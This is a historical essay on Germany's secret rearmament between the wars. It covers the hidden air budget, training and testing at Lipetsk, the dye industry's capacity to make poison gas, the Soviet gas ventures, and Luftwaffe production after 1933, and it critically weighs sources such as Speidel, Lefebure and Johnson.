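Helm Speidel's *Reichswehr und Rote Armee* (1953) is the fullest inside account of the army's contribution. Speidel worked on the secret air staff and flew in Russia between 1927 and 1933. He wrote from memory, because those involved had destroyed most of the documents as they went along. By his account, the army's hidden air inspectorate had about 10 million marks a year in the decade before 1933. About 5 million went on training and other activities in Germany, 2 million on running Lipetsk, and about 3 million on technical work (research, development, testing and buying equipment).

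Luft Hansa's yearly subsidy was six times the army's technical budget for aircraft, though only part of the subsidy can have gone to new aircraft. The army could pay for prototypes but had far too little money to sustain an aircraft industry.

Officials hid this money by preparing two budgets. A few ministers and chosen members of parliament's budget committee saw the secret one. The full parliament voted on a version that replaced the secret spending with invented items, each with a plausible justification.

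The general staff set the tactical requirements for new military aircraft, a secret section of the army's ordnance office managed the technical work, and private firms designed and built the machines. Test pilots flew them first at the firms' own airfields and then at Rechlin, a secret army test site north of Berlin. Archivführer Kolonialzeit's *Air Force testing sites (inventory)* dates the first units responsible for preparing such sites to 1920, the year the Treaty of Versailles came into force.

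Civilian work could hide military design only until an aircraft became visibly military. Engineers could test aerial cameras fully in Germany, because survey companies and foreign customers bought them. They could not test guns, bombs, bombsights or fighter gunsights in the air without giving the secret away.

### Designing under the Nine Rules

Until August 1926 the firms also had to respect the performance limits in the Nine Rules. Junkers got round these limits with the G 24, Luft Hansa's three-engined night airliner. He presented the first examples for approval as the G 23, with weak engines, and fitted stronger ones outside Germany. The airframe, the expensive part to design, stayed the same. His Swedish subsidiary later turned the G 24 into a bomber, which he sold to the Soviet Union.

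Heinkel's HD 17, a two-seat reconnaissance aircraft, broke the rules. It reached Lipetsk in June 1926, two months before the limits lapsed, and could fly at 240 km/h, far above the original limit of 170 km/h. It had two fixed guns firing forward, a movable gun for the observer behind the pilot, and fittings for bombs. The rear fuselage also had a shape that no civil customer would have asked for. Heinkel swept it upwards so that the tail stood level with the observer's gun, which reduced the area he could not hit.

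Some writers credit the limits with pushing German designers towards the efficient all-metal monoplane, and their reasoning is sound but limited. If a designer may not use a bigger engine, he can gain speed only by reducing drag and weight. A single wing strong enough to need no struts or wires reduces drag, and good metal construction helps reduce weight. Theodore von Kármán relied on the same logic when he praised what gliders taught German engineers.

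The dates do not fit, however. Junkers patented a hollow body to enclose parts producing no lift in 1910, a hollow wing in 1916, and a monoplane with self-supporting wings in 1918. A German lieutenant about to fly the all-metal Junkers J 1 in December 1915 described colleagues who doubted the "tin donkey" would leave the ground. The F 13, the all-metal airliner on which Junkers built his civil business, first flew in June 1919, a few days before Germany signed the treaty.

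*Zwischen Evolution und Revolution* (Hassinger 2013), a history of aircraft materials, traces Germany's early lead in metal aircraft to the economic strain of the First World War, which encouraged experiments. It also describes pressures that affected every country. In the decade after 1918, the weight carried by each square metre of wing roughly quadrupled and speeds nearly doubled. Airlines also wanted aircraft that lasted. In the United States, where no treaty restricted anyone, civil manufacturers led the change to metal. The Nine Rules may have kept German designers focused on efficiency, but they were not the source of the idea of building in metal. When Heinkel ignored the rules, he built a biplane of steel tube and fabric.

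The limits did hold back fighters. They capped single-seaters at 60 horsepower, enough only for a sports aircraft. When the Reichswehr urgently wanted fighters in 1923, no German firm had one ready for series production.

### The wind tunnel at Göttingen

Designers could also draw on the Aerodynamic Research Institute in Göttingen, founded in 1907, which had tested airships and aeroplanes in its wind tunnels. Its successor is the German Aerospace Center (DLR). In DLR's *From the car to the tram brake*, chief archivist Jessika Wichner explains how the institute survived the 1920s. She writes that aeronautical research was banned until 1922, although the treaty's air clauses mention only manufacture and import, not research. Losing aircraft contracts would have hurt the institute in any case.

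The institute found other customers. In 1921 Edmund Rumpler, a former aircraft designer, brought in his teardrop-shaped car for testing, and Daimler later sent models of racing cars. Albert Betz, the deputy director, measured the drag of locomotives. When the Ruhr occupation drove up the price of coal, he applied what he knew about propellers to wind turbines, and in 1926 he published a theory of rotor blades that engineers still use. Berlin's tram company had brakes tested in 1928. Makers of vacuum cleaners paid the institute to measure how easily air passed through their dust bags, and the Swiss Ski Federation paid it to find the best posture for a ski jumper.

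The work on dust bags taught the staff nothing about bombers, but the fees helped keep the wind tunnel running and the staff together. Some of the other work, such as calculating the flow over turbine blades, used the same theory as aircraft design, because a turbine blade is a rotating wing.

DLR's *Between World War I, the Treaty of Versailles and rearmament* (2026) summarises a history by Michael Kamp. Kamp finds that militarily relevant research continued indirectly through civil aviation projects, work for industry, vehicle engineering and wind energy. The institute kept its organisation and staff, stayed in close contact with the military, and both preserved and advanced aerodynamic knowledge. After 1933 the Nazi government expanded aviation research from this base.

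Wichner calls the treaty a "catalyst" for the institute because it widened the institute's expertise. That is plausible for wind turbines and cars, but it does not mean that aircraft research went faster than it would have with aircraft contracts. Wichner also notes that the institute still relied heavily on outside work after the Allies relaxed the restrictions in 1925.

### The fighters that Germany had to buy

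The Ruhr crisis of 1923 provides the clearest evidence of what civil work could not supply. Officers feared a wider conflict with France and wanted fighters at once. Junkers could not deliver military aircraft from his new plant near Moscow before early 1924, and Heinkel's firm was too young to build many machines quickly. Junge recounts in *Lipetsk, the hidden German flying school* that in September 1923 three former officers in civilian clothes went to the Netherlands to see Anthony Fokker, who had built fighters for Germany during the war. One of them was Kurt Student, the captain who had competed in the gliding contests on the Wasserkuppe.

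They ordered a hundred fighters, fifty of the older D.XI and fifty of the new D.XIII, and told Fokker the aircraft were for Argentina. The money came from a fund for resistance in the Ruhr. According to Junge, the D.XIII had a ceiling of about 7,500 metres and a 570-horsepower British engine, more than nine times as powerful as the Nine Rules allowed for a German single-seater. She calls it the fastest fighter in Europe at the time.

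The German government called off resistance in the Ruhr on 26 September, before the aircraft were ready. The Reichswehr now owned a hundred fighters, bought for the emergency, that it could not fly in Germany. It sold the D.XIs, which ended up in Romania, and in mid-1925 shipped the D.XIIIs in crates from Stettin to Leningrad. They became the first fighters at the Lipetsk school.

### Factories abroad

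Several firms opened plants in countries where the treaty did not apply. Dornier built his most successful flying boat, the Wal, at Marina di Pisa in Italy from 1922, and sold military versions of it. He later opened a works at Altenrhein, on the Swiss shore of Lake Constance, where he built the twelve-engined Do X. Junkers used a subsidiary at Limhamn in southern Sweden to produce armed aircraft. Junkers also gave some designs separate civil and military names. The A 48, an unarmed two-seater, became the K 47 fighter when fitted with guns. Three K 47s were at Lipetsk from 1930.

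These plants let designers exceed the Allied limits and gave them military customers. But the plants were commercial businesses in countries that did not want to host a German air force.

The Soviet Union was willing to go much further. Germany and the Soviet Union were both outsiders in the Europe that the peace treaties had created, and both were hostile to Poland. General Hans von Seeckt, the army commander, wanted German firms to make banned weapons on Soviet soil, where Allied inspectors could not go and where the factories might one day supply Germany in a war with France. The Soviets wanted capital and expertise. Under the Soviet concession system, a foreign company leased and ran a factory and shared the profits with the state.

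The most important concession was the Junkers aircraft plant at Fili, outside Moscow, in which the Reichswehr began to invest directly in March 1922. Johnson describes it as one of the most productive aircraft factories in the Soviet Union but a disappointment to both sides. Soviet Russia was poor and chaotic after its civil war, and Junkers lost heavily. The aircraft also caused problems. The Germans first planned to use a Junkers fighter at Lipetsk because the Soviets had chosen the same type, so it would have attracted no attention. They gave it up after tests in which it went into a dangerous spin when the pilot corrected the rudder at high speed.

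### The disclosure of December 1926

Junkers himself helped make the arrangement public. *Sowing the Wind*, an earlier article by Johnson in War on the Rocks, recounts that he leaked details of the German programme in Russia to members of parliament after his losses. The *Manchester Guardian* printed the story in early December 1926. On 16 December Philipp Scheidemann, a leading Social Democrat, repeated it in parliament with more details. The editor who introduced Speidel's article compared the speech with later evidence and found much of it right or half right. Scheidemann knew of the defence ministry's special group for Russia, its front companies, some of the officers, the Junkers contract and the financing.

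The government fell after a vote of no confidence, but Scheidemann's speech had little effect on the secret work. The debate focused on three ships that had brought Soviet shells to Stettin, and it became a quarrel between Social Democrats and Communists over whether Moscow was arming the enemies of German workers. Scheidemann was vague about other weapons work abroad. At most, the Reichswehr changed the pace of its Russian policy, and Johnson writes that Lipetsk expanded greatly from 1927.

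Historians disagree about how much ministers knew. Johnson calls the government largely ignorant of the army's activities in the Soviet Union. Speidel's editor has no doubt that the decade's chancellors, defence ministers and foreign ministers knew about the military side, and Speidel says he personally briefed one defence minister on the flying in Russia. Much of this testimony comes from former generals, who had an interest in sharing the responsibility. But they identify specific people, and the secret budget could hardly have passed without a finance minister's help. A few ministers probably knew a good deal, while most of parliament knew almost nothing until 1926.

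### What Lipetsk taught

The Junkers plant was an attempt to mass-produce weapons abroad. The airfield at Lipetsk, about 400 kilometres south-south-east of Moscow, had a more modest purpose, which was to train specialists and test prototypes, and it lasted until 1933. German staff began to develop it in 1924, and a formal agreement followed in April 1925. They built hangars, workshops, an engine test stand and a hospital, and ran the airfield themselves. To outsiders it looked like a Soviet air force squadron, with a few obsolete reconnaissance aircraft on view. The Germans wore civilian clothes or Soviet uniforms without badges of rank.

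Pupils had already learned to fly at the civilian schools in Germany. At Lipetsk they moved from flying alone to flying in small groups and then in a squadron of nine, the largest formation the school used. Two squadrons could practise fighting each other. The first courses, from 1925 to 1927, refreshed the skills of wartime fighter pilots. Serving officers followed in 1926. From 1928 the school accepted only young men as new fighter pilots, because the older men could not keep up. These recruits came straight from secondary school and had not yet formally joined the army.

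The instructors had only their memories and manuals from the end of the war to teach from, while foreign air forces had updated their doctrine. So a permanent group of instructors spent the winters trying out tactics, with skis on the aircraft when snow fell, and taught the results the following summer. Speidel thought this work was the most important result of the years in Russia. Airline flying could not have replaced it, because it required armed aircraft, opponents in the air and freedom to make mistakes.

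He also describes the school's weaknesses. The Fokkers wore out and nobody replaced them. They climbed poorly, and the school was short of oxygen equipment, so pilots got too little high-altitude practice. Partly for this reason, training shifted towards low-level attacks, and by the end of the 1920s the Germans had fitted some fighters with bomb racks. Each year the gap widened between the aircraft pupils flew and those German firms were developing.

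The school also trained observers, who navigated, took photographs, operated the radio and directed artillery from the air. Their course lasted a year, half of it theory in Berlin and half flying at Lipetsk, and ended with exercises alongside Soviet ground troops near Voronezh. They practised bombing less than their other tasks, and Lipetsk left Germany with very few men trained to drop bombs. The Reichswehr was then planning for fighter, reconnaissance and courier units, which Speidel calls purely defensive.

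### Testing weapons in the air

From 1928 the Germans tested aircraft and weapons at Lipetsk on a large scale. Pilots flew the prototypes in from Germany, and ships carried the other equipment to Leningrad. Johnson writes in his earlier article that all seven surviving German aircraft manufacturers sent prototypes, while in his later paper he mentions contracts with six of the seven. On either count, nearly the whole industry was designing military aircraft by the end of the decade.

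The army decided not to put these designs into production, because stored aircraft would soon have been out of date and there was little money to buy them. Instead, the army's engineers did the technical preparation for series production. In 1931 the army stopped waiting for better designs and adopted the types that had done well that year as its standard equipment. By 1933, Speidel writes, six types were ready for production: two fighters, two short-range reconnaissance aircraft and two long-range reconnaissance aircraft that could also serve as light bombers. Junge adds that in 1932 the army chose a medium bomber, the Dornier Do 11, despite its poor flying qualities.

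In return, Germany gave the Soviets knowledge as well as money. The Soviets could fly the German prototypes and examine their equipment, and German mechanics trained Soviet ground crews. According to Johnson, the Soviets also copied designs and stole blueprints when they felt they were getting too little, while the Germans borrowed Soviet ideas about paratroops and dive bombing. The Germans held some things back, such as their system for transmitting photographs by radio from an aircraft to the ground.

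### How many men passed through Lipetsk?

Published figures for Lipetsk range from about 450 trainees to 1,000 personnel or 1,200 pilots, mostly because they cover different groups of people.

| Figure | Who it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 120 | Fighter pilots trained, 1925 to 1933 | Speidel |
| About 100 | Observers trained, 1928 to 1930 | Speidel |
| 220 | Ground crew trained, 1924 to 1933 | Junge |
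| About 200, rising to 300 after 1930 | All Germans present in a typical summer | Speidel |
| Nearly 1,000 | German pilots, observers, mechanics and engineers who lived there at any time | War on the Rocks |

The first three rows add up to 440, which is probably the basis for "some 450 trainees". Half of them were ground crew. The figure of nearly 1,000 includes staff and visiting engineers as well as pupils, and it is believable because the test teams at the base changed from year to year.

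The figure of 1,200 pilots cannot be a count of men trained at Lipetsk. Speidel puts the summer courses at about 50 people a year, including observers. Nine summers would have produced about 450 pilots even if everyone had been a pilot and nobody had come twice. A better starting point for estimating the strength of the future air force is about 120 fighter pilots. Speidel says they needed only a very short conversion course before they could fly the latest fighters in action. He was proud of the school and may exaggerate, but most of these men had spent a whole summer doing little except practising air combat.

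### The industry in January 1933

When Hitler became chancellor, Germany had good aircraft designers but very little capacity to build their designs. During the First World War, some 35 German manufacturers had produced about 50,000 aircraft, by Hassinger's count. By the later 1920s only seven firms were left, and Junge puts the industry's workforce in 1931 at 3,000. The Bavarian Aircraft Works was bankrupt. Junkers, the pioneer of metal construction, was so short of money that its founder was in a weak position when the new government moved against him later in 1933.

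The army's six standard types existed as prototypes, drawings and production plans. Luft Hansa's orders had been too small to give factories much of the practice in series production that officials had promised the Reichswehr. The industry employed 3,000 people and had no recent experience of building hundreds of combat aircraft a year, or of training the workers and finding the engines, metal and machine tools needed to do so.

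## Why was the dye industry regarded as a weapons industry?

In January 1933 the German aircraft industry had good designs but few factories. The chemical industry, by contrast, had enormous factories throughout the 1920s, and during the First World War these had made almost all of Germany's poison gas and much of its explosives. Many Allied officers therefore regarded the dye works along the Rhine as arsenals. They were right that dye makers could switch to war production quickly, but some of the most forceful proponents of this argument also wanted to keep German dyes out of their own markets.

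### Dye works in wartime

By 1900 six German firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes. The best known were BASF at Ludwigshafen, Bayer at Leverkusen and Hoechst near Frankfurt. Hoechst began with five workmen in 1863 and employed 7,680 in 1912, along with 307 university-trained chemists. These figures come from Victor Lefebure's *The Riddle of the Rhine* (1921), a book-length warning about the industry. Lefebure had been a British gas officer and had surveyed the Rhine factories after the armistice. He acquired ties to the dye industry while writing the book.

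Gas production drew on the dye makers' materials, equipment and chemists. Chlorine and phosgene, two of the main gases of the war's first half, were ordinary materials in dye making. By Lefebure's count, three Rhine works produced 37 tons of chlorine a day in 1914 and 63 tons in 1918, less than double. The dye makers sold hundreds of products and made them with standard equipment that workers could switch between products. Hoechst made one war gas in its indigo plant without installing anything new. Mustard gas, a blistering agent that Germany first used in July 1917, required more new equipment. Ludwigshafen went from 12 production units to 72 for one stage of the process, but its staff had run such units before the war.

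The chemists were probably the hardest part of the industry for other countries to copy. The largest firms together employed about a thousand of them in 1914, and these chemists routinely made and tested thousands of new compounds. Firms that also sold drugs knew how to study a compound's effects on the body. When the government wanted a new gas, it called the firms to a meeting in Berlin, where they divided the work according to which of them had suitable plant. In 1916 the main dye makers formed a "community of interests" (*Interessengemeinschaft*, or IG) to pool profits and share technical knowledge.

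The firms had not planned any of this. In August 1914 they turned down a request from the Prussian War Ministry to make explosives, because their plants lacked the safeguards that insurers required. Then a German export ban and the British blockade cut them off from most of their customers and left equipment idle. The army was short of shells. General Erich von Falkenhayn, its commander at the time, later wrote that he had needed a weapon that would not overtax German industry, and that gas met this need. Lefebure concluded that Germany tried gas largely because it could make gas so easily. The idle plants and the shell shortage support his conclusion, but they don't explain why German leaders were willing to defy the Hague conventions against poison weapons.

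### Ammonia for fertiliser and explosives

Crops and explosives both need nitrogen in a chemically usable form. Germany used 222,500 tons of it in 1913, and just over half came from Chilean nitrate, which the British blockade later cut off. The chemist Fritz Haber had developed a process for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air and sold it to BASF in 1909. 1914-1918-online's *Haber, Fritz* (2017) notes that the process was important for both fertiliser and ammunition. Renn (2017), in his *Introduction* to a collection on chemical warfare, calls it a dual-use process and adds that modern farming still depends on it to feed the world.

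War demand greatly increased Germany's capacity to make nitrogen by Haber's process. The process supplied about 4,000 tons in 1913, according to newspaper figures that Lefebure reprints. By October 1919 the finished plants, at Oppau near Ludwigshafen and at Merseburg in central Germany, could make 300,000 tons a year. Lefebure believed that the process saved Germany from running out of explosives in 1915.

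Ammonia was even harder to police than poison gas. A dye works that switched to making gas changed its product, so an inspector who took samples on the right day might have noticed. An ammonia works made the same product in peace and war and only its customers changed, so an inspector would have had to trace the ammonia after it left the plant to detect a military purpose.

Lefebure argued that the Allies could have closed much of this capacity under Article 169, which covered special plant for making war material. He accepted that German soil needed fertiliser after years of neglect, but he estimated total German nitrogen capacity at more than 400,000 tons, nearly twice what the country had used in 1913. He regarded the excess as either a military reserve or a way to undercut foreign producers. His comparison assumed that farmers would use about as much fertiliser as before the war. Cheap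 synthetic fertiliser was likely to raise demand, so the excess was a weaker sign of military intent than he supposed.

### What Allied chemists found on the Rhine

In February 1919 a commission of Allied experts under Brigadier-General Harold Hartley, a British chemist, toured the factories in occupied Germany. Winston Churchill, then secretary of state for war, later confirmed to Parliament that the commission had clearly established a close connection between making poison gas and making dyes (Hansard, 1920). Hartley's report went further, warning that in future "every chemical factory must be regarded as a potential arsenal".

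Several visitors said the works looked little like arsenals. Leverkusen had twenty huge blocks, and Lefebure estimated that a single block might be making a hundred different compounds at once. One official mission asked to see the plant for a common photographic chemical. The guides showed them a building full of assorted equipment and explained that the firm avoided equipment that could make only one product. In many processes, the materials passed between closed vessels, so visitors could not see them.

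The managers were open about what they had done in the war. Carl Duisberg, the head of Bayer, proudly showed American officers a painted frieze of the company's factories around the walls of his office. Paintings in an anteroom showed workers making gas, filling shells and assembling gas masks. But at Oppau, the staff tried to protect the ammonia process. A US naval officer found them polite but sullen, and on his third day they threatened to complain to the peace conference if he stayed much longer. Lefebure blamed the Allies for this resistance, because they had accepted too readily that Oppau was mainly a fertiliser works.

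The managers also had reason to fear for their trade secrets. In April 1919 a member of the British Parliament complained that French and American chemical manufacturers had been able to inspect the German works but their British rivals had not. According to Hansard, he said the delay was seriously handicapping British industry. The Allies were sending people to the same factories both to look for weapons and to help their own firms compete, and a German manager could not easily tell which purpose a visitor had.

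### How fast did the plants change over?

Lefebure claimed that Germany took more than forty years to build its dye factories but that many of them were producing gas in bulk within forty days. His best evidence is about explosives. He reported that Bayer took six weeks to convert a dye plant at Leverkusen to TNT, and that the plant then produced 250 tons a month. He put the output of the whole IG at more than 2,000 tons of explosives a week and at least 3,000 tons of gas a month. The Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany a stock of about half a million shells, and at the wartime rate the IG could have filled them with explosives in under two days.

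These figures measure how fast a factory could change its product, which is only part of the conversion time. Chlorine needed no conversion, since the Rhine works were already making it by the ton when war broke out. Yet Germany's first large chlorine attack came on 22 April 1915, almost nine months into the war and about four months after Falkenhayn demanded something deadlier than irritants. The army needed that time to fill thousands of cylinders, train special troops, dig the cylinders in and wait for the right wind. Six weeks is therefore a fair estimate of how long some plants needed to change their product, but getting a working weapon took far longer.

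Mustard gas is a better measure of the dye industry's military value. Germany introduced it in July 1917. France, which had a weak dye industry, could not use it in return until June 1918, and Britain could not until September, so Germany had a lead of eleven to fourteen months. That lead might have decided a short war, and Haber warned in 1917 that Germany had to win within a year, before the Allies could make the same gas. Germany did not win, and its army then had no effective protection against Allied mustard gas.

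### Lefebure's case against the dye monopoly

Lefebure based his argument on a comparison between guns and gas. A country that wanted heavy guns or tanks needed specialised factories, many complicated parts and trained crews. These took time and were hard to hide, so inspectors could hope to find them. A few people in an ordinary laboratory could discover a new gas, and a dye works could then make it with equipment it already had. Chemists had discovered both phosgene and mustard gas in the nineteenth century with no military purpose. A careful government would make no gas in peacetime, when inspectors might catch it, because it could wait until war began.

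Lefebure thought that limiting other weapons would make gas more important. If two countries each had a small army and few guns, the one that could suddenly produce gas in bulk would have a large advantage. Germany was close to being the only such country, so Lefebure called disarmament "a hollow farce" as long as its monopoly lasted. He did not claim to know of any German plan to use it, but he wrote in the first chapter of his book that the monopoly would be a menace even if the people running it were above suspicion.

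The Allies could not simply close the dye industry, because the world needed its dyes and drugs. Lefebure proposed instead that they close the excess German plants and build up dye industries in other countries until no country had a monopoly. His plan aimed at balance more than disarmament, since it would have left several countries able to make poison gas quickly. He expected each of them to be safer because none could surprise the rest.

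### Did the dye makers' interests distort the argument?

Lefebure admitted that his remedy would benefit dye makers outside Germany, but argued that this was no objection unless critics could also refute his case. His logic was fair, but readers had good reason to check his facts carefully. The Chemical Foundation, an American body that held seized German dye patents, published an edition of his book in New York in 1923. Marshal Foch wrote a preface, and Field Marshal Sir Henry Wilson, the head of the British army, commended Lefebure's case that Britain's safety required a stronger dye industry.

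Politicians used the same argument when they debated trade. The member of Parliament who asked Churchill about the Hartley report in November 1920 wanted him to publish its introduction so that the public would understand why Britain was developing a dye industry. In December, Parliament banned unlicensed imports of synthetic dyes for ten years. The United States kept wartime controls on dye imports in 1921 and replaced them with high tariffs in 1922. Textile manufacturers in both countries opposed these restrictions because they wanted good, cheap dyes.

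Lefebure exaggerated in places. He wrote that more than half of what German guns fired in 1918 was gas, but the true share was probably nearer a quarter. His central claim, that dye plants could make gas, does not depend on his honesty, because the Germans had done it and Hartley's commission had seen the plants. The commercial interest matters more in judging his remedy, because a country could also build a state gas factory, as the United States did at Edgewood in Maryland. Nineteen months after entering the war, the United States could make 900 tons of mustard gas a month. Lefebure concedes in his preface that such factories were an alternative, though he calls them cumbersome and burdensome. A dye industry was a cheaper way to be ready for gas warfare, because customers paid for it in peacetime, but Britain and America did not strictly need one to be safe.

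### Reparation dyes and seized patents

The treaty let the Allies take part of their reparations in dyes, up to half of Germany's existing stocks and up to a quarter of its production until 1925. This conflicted with the aim of building rival industries, because free German dyes took customers from the new foreign producers and gave the German works a reason to keep running.

Invention & Technology, summarising work by the historian Kathryn Steen, describes how badly the scheme went for the United States. American textile makers wanted the dyes, but chemical firms did not. The government sent Charles Herty, a chemist who had campaigned for an American industry, to see what Germany could offer. He found plenty of simple dyes that American firms could already make and few of the complicated ones they could not. Much of the American share sat in European warehouses, while other Allies sold theirs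 abroad and flooded the market. The United States gave up the rest of its claim in 1922, and in 1930 it distributed the $1.6 million in proceeds to universities and textile researchers.

Seizing patents did more to help American producers directly. During the war, a US government official called the Alien Property Custodian had taken over German property, including thousands of chemical patents. In April 1919 the newly created Chemical Foundation bought most of the dye and chemical patents and began to license them to American companies, many of which were also its shareholders. Palmer and Garvan (1919), in *Aims and Purposes of the Chemical Foundation Incorporated*, defended the arrangement by describing the pre-war American industry as "saturated through and through" with German influence. A. Mitchell Palmer and Francis Garvan were not neutral, since each had served as custodian. The next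 administration sued to undo the sale, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1926.

Rival industries had in fact begun to grow during the war, when German dyes were unavailable. Lefebure gives these figures, in tons:

| Country | Dyes made, 1913 | Dyes made, 1918 | Dyes used at home, 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 135,000 | 135,000 or more | 20,000 |
| United States | 3,000 | 27,000 | 26,020 |
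| United Kingdom | 4,500 | 25,000 | 31,730 |
| France | 7,500 | 18,000 | 9,430 |
| Switzerland | 10,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| Other countries | 3,000 | 4,000 | 72,820 |

The German figure for 1918 must be capacity rather than output, because the blockade had closed most export markets. Even so, the German share fell from 83 per cent to about 61 per cent, and American production rose ninefold. By the time Lefebure's book appeared, the monopoly he described was already breaking up, at least for the simpler dyes. Tariffs and import licences then protected the new factories from German competition. The world ended up with more dye plants than it needed, and each was also a possible source of gas.

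### The founding of IG Farben

In response, BASF and five other German companies, including Bayer and Hoechst, merged in 1925 to form IG Farben, based in Frankfurt. BASF's *1925 / Foundation of IG Farbenindustrie AG* explains that the firms wanted to streamline production and sales after years of political unrest, reparations, coal shortages and French occupation. BASF has reason to stress hardship in its own history, but the explanation fits the state of the industry at the time. German dye makers had lost patents and markets abroad, and the world now had more dye capacity than it needed. The merger also completed a trend that had begun in 1904, when the six largest firms formed two profit-sharing groups.

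The merger that created IG Farben had military consequences whatever its motive. It combined most of the country's dye plants, its industrial chemists and the large ammonia works in one company. In 1916 the government had to call a meeting of separate firms to decide who would make what, but after 1925 it could deal with a single board. The Allies had tried to weaken the German industry by taking its dyes and patents and closing its markets, and this pressure also encouraged its firms to merge.

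### Secret gas research in Germany

The Reichswehr did not need to hide the large dye plants, which were lawful, but it did have to hide its weapons research and any gas production, both of which were small in scale.

Haber was central to the research. During the war he had used gas to kill insects in mills and granaries, and he saw that pest control could serve as cover. He moved the pharmacology department of his Berlin institute into a government research centre for agriculture and forestry, where it operated as a laboratory for animal physiology. The Reichswehr secretly paid its running costs. The staff developed and tested poisons for both pest control and war.

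The cover worked because the pest control was real. Scientists in this network also developed the cyanide pesticide Zyklon B, which the Nazis later used to murder people in extermination camps. Haber, who was of Jewish descent and left Germany in 1933, did not foresee this.

### Hugo Stoltzenberg's ventures

For production, the Reichswehr turned to Hugo Stoltzenberg, a chemist and businessman who took on projects for it between 1922 and 1926. After the war he had worked at Breloh, a former filling depot for gas shells, with a company that recycled leftover war gases. He also sold chemical weapons to Spain and directed the installation of a gas factory near Madrid, helping Spain make a weapon that Germany could not lawfully produce. The Spanish army used gas against rebels in the Rif mountains of Morocco.

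Stoltzenberg's Soviet venture was less successful. The hobby history site *war and social upheaval* names him as the German partner in Bersol, a gas plant near Samara disguised as a civilian factory and funded by the German military. According to Vandenbroeck, who runs another history website, the Soviets had expected enough gas for half a million shells a year. By 1925 Bersol was producing fertiliser and small quantities of phosgene. Moscow sent Vladimir Ipatieff, a former head of its chemical weapons programme, to inspect the plant, and he reported that it seemed unsafe and wholly unfit for mass production.

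Neither site is a strong source, but Bersol's failure resembles that of the Junkers aircraft plant at Fili. In both cases a German businessman tried to reproduce abroad an industry that depended at home on trained workers, reliable suppliers and neighbouring factories. Bersol also suggests a limit to Lefebure's argument, since a German chemist with money and a new plant on the Volga could barely make the gas that a large dye works on the Rhine could make easily.

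### Tomka and what the tests achieved

After Bersol, the Reichswehr concentrated on testing. From 1926, German and Soviet scientists worked together at Podosinki, near Moscow, and at Tomka, in the Volga region. They tested new gases, ways of spreading them and treatments for casualties, as Johnson recounts in War on the Rocks. Wikipedia's *Tomka gas test site* places Tomka about 20 kilometres from Volsk. Two German chemists and Yakov Fishman, the head of the Red Army's chemical directorate, ran it jointly under an agreement signed by fictitious companies.

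Wikipedia gives the site's dates as 1926 to 1933, but a former member of the German staff said it operated from 1928 to 1931 and was dismantled in 1933. The longer period may cover the whole agreement and the shorter one the main testing.

The Soviet Union probably gained more from the arrangement in the short term. The German military helped Fishman hire scientists and firms that the ban had driven underground. By 1931, according to War on the Rocks, German scientists and engineers were managing about half of the Soviet chemical weapons production programme. Germany gained test results and a small group of specialists who had kept in practice. Its dye works could not have supplied either while the ban was in force.

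Johnson writes that the tests also convinced Reichswehr leaders that gas would not suit the kind of war they were planning, in which tanks, aircraft and infantry would advance quickly together. Gas had suited the fixed trenches of 1915 to 1918, but an army on the move would have to fight in masks and might have to cross ground it had contaminated itself.

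## How quickly did the civilian base become an air force after 1933?

In January 1933 German firms had several combat aircraft ready for production but no factory that could build them in large numbers. The industry built an average of 164 aircraft a month in 1934 and 691 in 1939. These totals make the conversion look faster than it was, because fewer than half of the aircraft built in 1934 were combat types, and trained crews were even scarcer than good aircraft.

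| Year | Aircraft produced | Combat types | Combat share | People employed in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 368 | 0 | 0% | About 4,000 (end of January) |
| 1934 | 1,968 | 840 | 43% | 16,870 (start of the year) |
| 1935 | 3,183 | 1,823 | 57% | 59,600 (1 April) |
| 1936 | 5,112 | 2,530 | 49% | 110,600 (April) |
| 1937 | 5,606 | 2,651 | 47% | 167,200 (1 April) |
| 1938 | 5,235 | 3,350 | 64% | 204,100 (1 October) |
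| 1939 | 8,295 | 4,733 | 57% | No comparable figure |

The output figures come from HyperWar Foundation's *Development of German Air Power, 1933–34*, an appendix to the British official history of war production. It prints 2,561 combat aircraft for 1937, but the total adds up only with 2,651, so two digits were probably swapped. The employment figures come from the website Weapons and Warfare, which reposts what appears to be Wilhelm Deist's account in *Germany and the Second World War*, a scholarly history from the German military's research office. They cover makers of airframes and engines but not firms that supplied equipment or did repairs. The starting figure of about 4,000 is above the 3,000 that Junge gives for 1931.

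Between 1936 and 1938 the aircraft industry's workforce nearly doubled while aircraft output hardly changed. The factories were switching to a new generation of bombers and fighters, which probably took far more work per aircraft than the earlier trainers and biplanes. Counting aircraft therefore understates the industry's effort by 1938 and overstates the fighting value of what it delivered in 1934.

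### A new ministry and a plan for 400 bombers

Hermann Göring became Reich commissioner for aviation on 30 January 1933, the day Hitler took office, with Erhard Milch of Lufthansa as his state secretary. On 10 May their office absorbed the defence ministry's air section and became the Reich Air Ministry, which controlled both civil and military flying. In early June its staff included only 76 serving and retired officers. Göring's standing in the Nazi Party secured the Luftwaffe a generous share of the money and independence from the army and navy. He did little of the work himself, and Milch ran the expansion until 1936.

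In May 1933 Milch received a memorandum called "The German Air Fleet" from Robert Knauss, the Lufthansa director who later commanded the airline's auxiliary bombers. Knauss feared that France and Poland would attack before Germany had rearmed. According to Deist's account on Weapons and Warfare, Knauss wanted Germany to build about 390 four-engined bombers quickly and secretly, supported by ten reconnaissance squadrons, so that any attacker would risk heavy bombing at home. Admiral Tirpitz had justified the Kaiser's battle fleet with a similar theory of risk. Knauss argued that two small battleships or five more army divisions would barely change the balance of power in Europe, while the price of the two ships would buy 400 large bombers.

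Knauss also thought the army's air units and Lufthansa's organisation could combine into an air force "in a surprisingly short time". As an airline director, he could judge how many aircraft and airfields his company had, but he did not discuss where the officers and bomber crews would come from. Milch nevertheless told him that he agreed completely.

The army opposed building a fleet for independent bombing. Colonel Konrad Gossler, who headed the operations section of its disguised general staff, argued that an enemy could bomb German cities just as easily. He added that people had predicted the end of older weapons whenever a new one appeared, and had always been wrong. The factories were a more serious obstacle. ibiblio's *The Luftwaffe*, a chapter by the historian Williamson Murray, reports that Milch's planners found an industry without the designers, capacity or experience to build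 such a fleet. In August 1933 the defence minister, Werner von Blomberg, ruled out an air force designed only for independent bombing. He wanted one that could also fight alongside the army and navy.

Junkers and Dornier received contracts to develop a four-engined bomber in May 1934, and the ministry hoped to mass-produce it by 1938. The ministry dropped both designs after 1936. Murray blames the lack of powerful engines. Deist finds the reasons unclear, but points to the death in June 1936 of Walther Wever, the chief of the air staff, who had started the project.

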